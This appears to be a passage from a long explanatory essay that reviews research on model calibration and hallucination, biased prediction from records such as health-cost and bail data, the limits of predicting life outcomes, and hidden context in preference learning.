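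*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images and found that even the best often relied on misleading cues. Further training on artificial examples helped them handle kinds of cue that the examples didn't cover, but it lowered their overall performance. The newer models that have since replaced these may do better.

Variety may also help more than size. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, groups of small language models outperformed larger single models under distribution shift, although pushing the small models to differ didn't help further. The evidence is thin, but it fits the buzzer example, where more data should help if they contain exceptions to the coincidence. But nothing in the same inky photographs would teach a larger network to ignore the ink.

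### Calibration

A model that can't avoid errors could at least indicate when they are likely. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the statements it makes with 70 per cent confidence are true.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 of its answers, of which 48 are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the second has none. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an expected calibration error of

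0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

A second model gets the same 72 answers right but always reports 72 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score takes account of this by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.198 against 0.202 for the second.

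### Before and after post-training

Training a language model to predict the next token produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using methods such as training on examples of good answers and rewards based on human preferences. Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions because probabilities that are systematically too high or too low increase their training loss.

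In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models from 2024 and 2025 before and after post-training. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave each answer option.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
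|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error grew by about 16 points on average, with 13 from post-training and the rest from the chat format.

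This comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. *BaseCal* (2026) reports overconfidence after training on example answers as well as after training on human feedback, so feedback is probably only part of the cause. Rewards for being right may also contribute. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse, and that adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its average Brier penalty is 0.24 when it reports 60 per cent confidence and 0.4 when it reports 100 per cent.

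Base models' good calibration also depends on how researchers measure confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each answer option, the average calibration error was 39 points even before post-training and 61 points after.

The researchers also showed the post-trained models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on who gives it, so this difference is bias. Attributing the answer to the user reduced overconfidence without retraining.

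### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training.

In the first stage, the difficult facts are those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model asked for a birthday missing from its data could reasonably give each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but any date the model then produces will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's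 idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so they tend to favour models that guess.

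Their remedy is to tell the model, as part of each question, that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and that "I don't know" costs nothing. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a misprint.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2 points. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, since special tests for hallucination get much less attention.

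### Do models respond to penalties?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got slightly more right than o4-mini, at 21.8 per cent compared with 20.2 per cent.

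They then tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading this lowered every model's accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and raised the other three models' scores too. Without the double check, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they still answered so often that at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

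Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a more discouraging result. When they raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, the models declined to answer hardly any more often, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99 per cent confidence. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. The two studies may disagree because they used different models, questions and instructions.

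When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark that penalises wrong answers, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Scores are better on the current, harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12 per cent wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 4 per cent. A model can keep this share low without knowing much, by declining whenever it is unsure, and the far smaller LFM3-1.7B has a share of 8 per cent.

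### Objections to the grading argument

Bad grading can't be the only cause of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such grading amplifies errors that have other causes, including flawed data. Kalai and colleagues would largely agree, since their account begins with base models, which benchmarks have not yet shaped. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the factual questions while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers can evidently train a model to decline before the benchmarks change.

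Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone. Even a model that follows stated confidence thresholds perfectly may choose a bad one when none is stated. Their scoring also doesn't account for answers such as "probably in autumn", which can be more useful than either a date or a refusal.

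Penalties can also be used in training. A single fixed penalty teaches the model only one trade-off between answering and declining, so *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow whatever confidence target the user sets. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability.

### Missing uncertainty and unspoken uncertainty

The benefit of better grading depends on whether an overconfident model has any internal sign of doubt. If it does, training may only need to get the model to express that doubt in its answers; otherwise, the model must first learn when it is likely to be wrong.

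Repeating a question can show whether a model is uncertain. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain on its own, but the differences between them, which the double check uses, show that the model's probabilities were spread over many dates.

Researchers can also study confidence by examining a model's internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activity of base models that corresponds to confidence. Shifting the activity of the post-trained versions along the same direction changed the confidence they stated, and this kind of editing improved calibration on mathematics problems. Post-training therefore hadn't erased the signal, and some overconfidence may occur because models don't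 use it when they answer.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in the confidence that models state. They applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models did not use in their own decisions. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for declining every question, so their stated confidence was still much too high.

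*If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (Naru News, 2026) summarises Anthropic's research on a mechanism that could produce such gaps. One model had an internal circuit for "I don't know" that was active by default and switched off when a name was familiar. If the name was familiar but the requested fact was not, the circuit could switch off by mistake, and the model made up an answer. Its answers might still vary between attempts, so some trace of uncertainty could remain.

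The lamp reader has no such trace, because it makes the same confident mistake every time somebody switches on a lamp by hand. Training several networks and comparing them can reveal uncertainty that no single network represents. Networks with different values of a and b would give different predictions as soon as the buzzer broke. But networks that had all learned to rely on surgical ink would make the same mistake about an inked mole, and the engineer would discover it only by photographing that mole with and without the ink.

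## What do models trained on records about people leave out?

Records about people are rarely simple to check. Hospitals, courts and banks keep them for their own purposes, such as sending bills and scheduling hearings. A model trained on these records can learn only from what somebody wrote down.

A model can fit records very well and still be wrong about the people they describe. The recorded quantity may be a proxy for the one that matters. Outcomes may be missing for everyone who received a particular decision. Much of what shapes a person's life may never be recorded, and a prediction may itself change what happens to the person.

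### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

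At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm didn't receive patients' race as an input.

The problem arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination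 by doctors.

A more accurate model of costs wouldn't solve this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can't get time off work for appointments and so costs $1,800 less. A perfect predictor of costs would correctly predict the difference and still give that patient a lower score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each predictor ranked highest.

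| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors look reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The developer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target combining health and costs, the excess illnesses among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent.

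The new targets are proxies too. A count of illnesses gives a mild condition the same weight as a serious one, and a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor. The health systems also want to know who would benefit most from extra care, which is a question about an intervention. They assume the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but they can't confirm this from bills or diagnoses.

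### Outcomes that nobody observed

The hospital's records covered what happened to all its patients, but in bail cases the judge's decision determines which outcomes are recorded. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the trial. Records show whether released defendants are accused of another crime, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

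Omissions from a file are particularly serious when judges act on the missing information. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but 20 of them make threats in the courtroom, so the judge jails those 20 and releases the rest. Eight of the 80 released defendants commit another crime, and a model trained on these outcomes predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone with such a file. If the true risk among the jailed defendants is 40 per cent, releasing all 100 would lead to 16 crimes, but the model would predict only 10.

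*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges handle 1,000 cases each, and the lenient one releases 900 defendants and the strict one 800. An algorithm selects the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 for jail. That leaves 800, the same number the strict judge released, and the records show whether each of them committed a crime. If 120 did, compared with 150 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose the additional 100 defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

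This comparison requires no guesses about unobserved outcomes, but it tests a lenient judge and an algorithm together rather than the algorithm alone. The lenient judge had already removed 100 people from the pool, perhaps because of threats or other signs that aren't in the file. The comparison also can't show whether it would be safe to release the people whom even lenient judges jail.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Either policy would release some people whom judges jailed, so the figures depend on estimates of what those people would have done if released. Comparing judges makes the estimates more believable, but it can't confirm them for defendants whom every judge would jail.

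Judges may also have goals other than preventing crime in general, such as preventing violence in particular or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues found that all categories of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities shrank. This answers the objection for those two goals, but a judge may also consider things the data don't measure, such as who will look after a defendant's children.

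### How predictable are lives?

Even a dataset designed specifically to study people's lives may support only poor predictions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had spoken to parents, teachers and the children themselves, visited their homes and given them psychological tests.

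The contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the household had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

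The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family, and at 0.2 the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be with that average. A simple model did nearly as well as the best entries with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

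The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Agreement was poor evidence of accuracy, as it is for networks with similar representations. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high or very low grades.

The low scores don't necessarily make the models useless. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes with different frequencies, which in the Challenge ranged from 6 per cent for eviction to 23 per cent for job training. Suppose a model correctly splits families into two equal groups, one with a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other with a 10 per cent risk. Its R² would be only about 0.03, but a charity that can help just a few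 families would still find it valuable. A landlord who used the same model to reject tenants would turn away nine families who would not have faced eviction for every one that would.

### Why the predictions failed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why grades were so hard to predict. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the prediction or the child's actual grades.

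Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose two children have identical records, but one has an average grade of 2 and the other has an average grade of 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which leaves an irreducible error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 adds a learning error of 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

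The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the researchers had collected the data. The father of a girl called Bella died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.
- Other events were brief. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term studying in the basement, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75 that term, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs.
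- Some facts existed in time, but nobody had asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Lola's average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.
- Some answers were too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In fact her mother ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

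The questionnaire recorded the same answer for Hennessey as for children with much milder problems at home, so even a perfect model would have had to treat them alike on this point.

Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. The details that seemed to matter differed from family to family. One boy's landlord, for instance, had built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. Adding questions could reduce the irreducible error, but it would also make learning harder. With 1,000 variables, a model that considers each variable and each pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge provided grades for only 2,121 children.

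The interviews can't show how much each source contributed to the errors. Surprising results are also easy to explain afterwards. Some children do well at school after losing a parent, so a model with data on the death of Bella's father might still have predicted her grades badly.

### Do larger records help?

Government registers cover far more people than any survey, which should reduce learning error. Researchers have recently trained transformers on register data by treating a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. An earlier model used Danish records with a special code for each kind of event. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark et al., 2025) instead turns Swedish records into ordinary sentences, so that existing language models can use the word meanings they have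 already learned.

The largest of these efforts gives little reason to expect a breakthrough. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a transformer trained on about 19 million life sequences. These covered education, income, work, relationships, parents and partners, and the number of neighbours, schoolmates and colleagues each person had. Births were still difficult to predict. A register may show that a couple has moved to a larger home, but it doesn't record whether they want a child or have been trying to have one.

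*LifeSentence* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a language model trained on surveys that follow the same people for years. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age when it happened 35.3 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning model. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many important events happen close together.

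This score isn't directly comparable with those from the Challenge. The next event in a life often follows closely from the last one, as when a student finishes a course, whereas Challenge participants predicted outcomes up to six years after most of the data were collected. Lundberg and colleagues had already suggested that short-term predictions might be an exception to the usual low accuracy.

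Different kinds of information may improve predictions more than additional records of the same kind. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. An essay can contain details that no questionnaire asks about. It also shows the writer's vocabulary and reasoning, which makes it especially informative about cognition and education, but it might reveal much less about a future eviction or birth.

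### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can also become accurate because somebody acts on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

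Suppose that at the bank's ordinary rate, 10 out of every 100 borrowers in some group would default. The bank raises the rate in line with its forecast, and the higher payments cause one extra default for every two that it forecasts:

defaults = 10 + forecast / 2.

The bank trains its first model on records from before it adjusted the rate, and the model forecasts 10 defaults. The bank then raises the rate, and 15 borrowers default. After retraining on the new records, the model forecasts 15 defaults, but there are 17.5. The next two results are 18.75 and about 19.4, and the distance from 20 halves each time. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, so retraining doesn't change it.

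Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its forecasts match the outcomes, so ordinary tests of accuracy can't detect a problem. Yet the model is wrong about what would happen without it, since half of the defaults occur only because the bank expected them. If nothing else had changed, an analyst who had kept the early records could plot defaults against forecasts and trace the line back to the 10 defaults that would occur without the forecast's influence. But after the forecast settles at 20, the new records all lie at one point on that line.

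Retraining doesn't always converge. If each predicted default caused more than one extra default, retraining would keep raising the forecasts until everybody defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model have only limited effects on the data. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

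Later work extends the guarantee. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review similar results for other settings, including generative models trained partly on their own output. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms with low regret, meaning they do little worse than the best fixed model in hindsight, lead to stability under much broader conditions. These results make stable forecasts easier to reach, but a stable forecast can still be as misleading as the bank's.

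A stable model may not even have the lowest possible loss. In a simple version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability

0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5).

The stable forecast is 0.75, which exactly matches the coin's probability of landing heads. A forecast of 0.83 raises that probability to only 0.77, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If a system can influence people in the same way, optimising its accuracy may favour making them more predictable over describing them correctly.

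To measure a model's effect, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without it. Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares different models in use and doesn't cover the case of no model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) adds this case and defines the deployment effect as the difference in outcomes. In the bank example, the effect is 10 extra defaults per 100 borrowers. The bank could measure it by giving some randomly chosen applicants the ordinary rate, whatever their forecast.

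### Are human judges any better?

A court that stops using an algorithm still has to make predictions, and human judges also leave out and misjudge a lot. A judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a doctor may know little about patients who rarely come in. A fair assessment therefore has to compare the algorithm with the people who would otherwise decide.

In a study of bail decisions, Ashesh Rambachan of MIT found that a substantial share of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, given characteristics such as their age, race and past conduct, the Jerusalem Post reported.

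Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges may override simply because they want to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better.

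Judges do see things that the file omits, such as threats in the courtroom, but most apparently don't gain from this information, perhaps because they give too much weight to signs that mean little. The minority who beat the algorithm show that the missing information can be useful. A court might therefore do better to find out whose overrides help than to ban overrides or always allow them.

People without legal training can sometimes predict reoffending about as well as an algorithm. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts use, was right 65 per cent of the time, so it was wrong about more than one defendant in three. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*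 (2020) repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms did better than people when participants were not told after each prediction whether it was correct. Judges rarely get such quick feedback.

Doctors did little to correct the health algorithm, even though they could examine their patients and had access to their records. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2 per cent Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9 per cent.

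Most of these comparisons give the algorithm an advantage because they score both sides on a recorded outcome, usually the one it learned to predict. If a doctor gives a place to a lonely patient who is struggling to cope at home, this may count as a mistake because the patient's bills and diagnoses look unremarkable.

A widely used algorithm can also repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals, while one judge's bad habits affect only the cases in one courtroom. But the algorithm's error is easier to measure and correct, as the health algorithm's developer found when it changed the target, and correcting it is faster than retraining thousands of doctors.

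Lundberg and colleagues recommend focusing less on accuracy and more on whether predictions lead to decisions that improve people's lives. Courts could test this by providing an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results with those of the other cases. Hospitals could offer the extra care to randomly chosen patients with middling scores, to see whether the programme helps people whom the algorithm does not currently select.

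## What do models trained on human judgements and behaviour leave out?

Developers train models on people's judgements and choices, as well as on records of what happened to people, such as hospital bills and court files. A choice is still a proxy for what a person wants and rarely comes with a reason, although judgements and choices may seem to show what matters to people more directly than those records do.

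Information about people can go missing at different stages. It may never be recorded, as when a rater picks one of two answers without explaining why. Training may lose it by averaging many people's views into a single score. The information may also be in the model but never show up in its outputs, in which case collecting more data won't help.

### Turning choices into scores

During post-training, developers often show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They then train a preference model to give every answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

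e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, and A is better for them by one unit of benefit. The other 30 per cent prefer B, which is better for them by ten units. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted scores differ by

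u(A) − u(B) = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The preference model therefore ranks A higher. But A's average advantage over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 units, so people would be better off on average with B.

More comparisons wouldn't help. If the majority preferred A by ten units and the minority preferred B by one, people would make the same choices, but A would now be better by 6.7 units on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that no method can always rank options by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

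"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the preference model. This includes who is choosing, what standard they apply and what mistakes they make. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but may leave others unable to afford college.

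Mistakes can reveal something about how much people care. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own benefits as the scores. People in the majority would then choose A only 73 per cent of the time, and those in the minority almost never. A would still rank higher, but it would win only 51 per cent of all comparisons, and its lead in score would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.05.

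### An accidental voting system

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two options, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. They assume unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with both B and C, so its average is 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 70 per cent. The preference model therefore gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B.

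Raters can also influence the result by lying. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

The Borda count usually produces the same ranking as average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. It also tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. This is bad for the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average benefit is hard to calculate because it requires comparing one person's units with another's. Developers may have good reasons to choose either rule, but many have probably never realised they were choosing one.

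### Learning a distribution instead of a score

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the preference model to give each answer a distribution of possible scores. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and they did not tell the model which standard applied. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious score in the last row is the value that only 1 per cent of the distribution falls below.

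| Training data | Score used | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halves the single score's failure rate and lowers accuracy on helpfulness by only two points. It works because answers that are helpful but harmful have a wide distribution, so its bottom is low.

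However, learning a distribution doesn't recover how strongly people feel. One version of the method describes each answer's score by a mean and a variance. For A to win 70 per cent of the time, its mean must lead by about 0.52 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 1 and a lead of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10 both fit the data perfectly. A has the higher mean in both cases, even though B has the higher average benefit.

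Later work tries to supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough labels for individual answers, such as "good", "normal" or "bad", which AI models can produce cheaply. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods designed for diverse preferences generally still assume everyone's preferences are equally strong. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that distributional preference learning mainly detects hidden context. The paper instead aims to adapt a system's behaviour to different users without knowing who gave which feedback.

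### Disagreement, error or no opinion

A 70–30 split in choices between A and B can arise even when people don't disagree. It might mean that 70 per cent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. But it might also mean that everyone chooses A seven times out of ten, or that 40 per cent prefer A while the rest have no opinion and choose at random.

Asking everyone the same question again would help distinguish these cases. People with firm preferences would always repeat their answer. If everyone chose A at random seven times out of ten, 58 per cent would give the same answer twice, compared with 70 per cent in the coin-toss example. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have stable preferences before adapting models to each rater. Methods for representing diverse values can't help if the raters had no view.

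Disagreement can also come from an ambiguous question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a system can account for several acceptable interpretations during training and still end up with only one as its target.

Majority voting removes disagreement from the labels before training begins. Suppose each rater has a two-thirds chance of calling a certain kind of post "offensive" and a one-third chance of calling it "hateful". With three raters per post, the majority label is "offensive" 74 per cent of the time. With 25 raters, this rises to 96 per cent. A model trained on the majority labels would be very confident about posts that a third of people would label differently, and adding raters would make it more overconfident.

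*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports such overconfidence in models trained on a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post. It suggests that preference models may have the same problem but doesn't test this. With so few raters, the study also couldn't distinguish a real difference in values from one person misreading a post.

### Predicting what people will choose

Other researchers train models to imitate people's behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents the best-known example, Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments. They turned each participant's session into a text that described the task, the choices and the results, and counted only the choices towards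 the loss.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. So Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, while the psychologists' models gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

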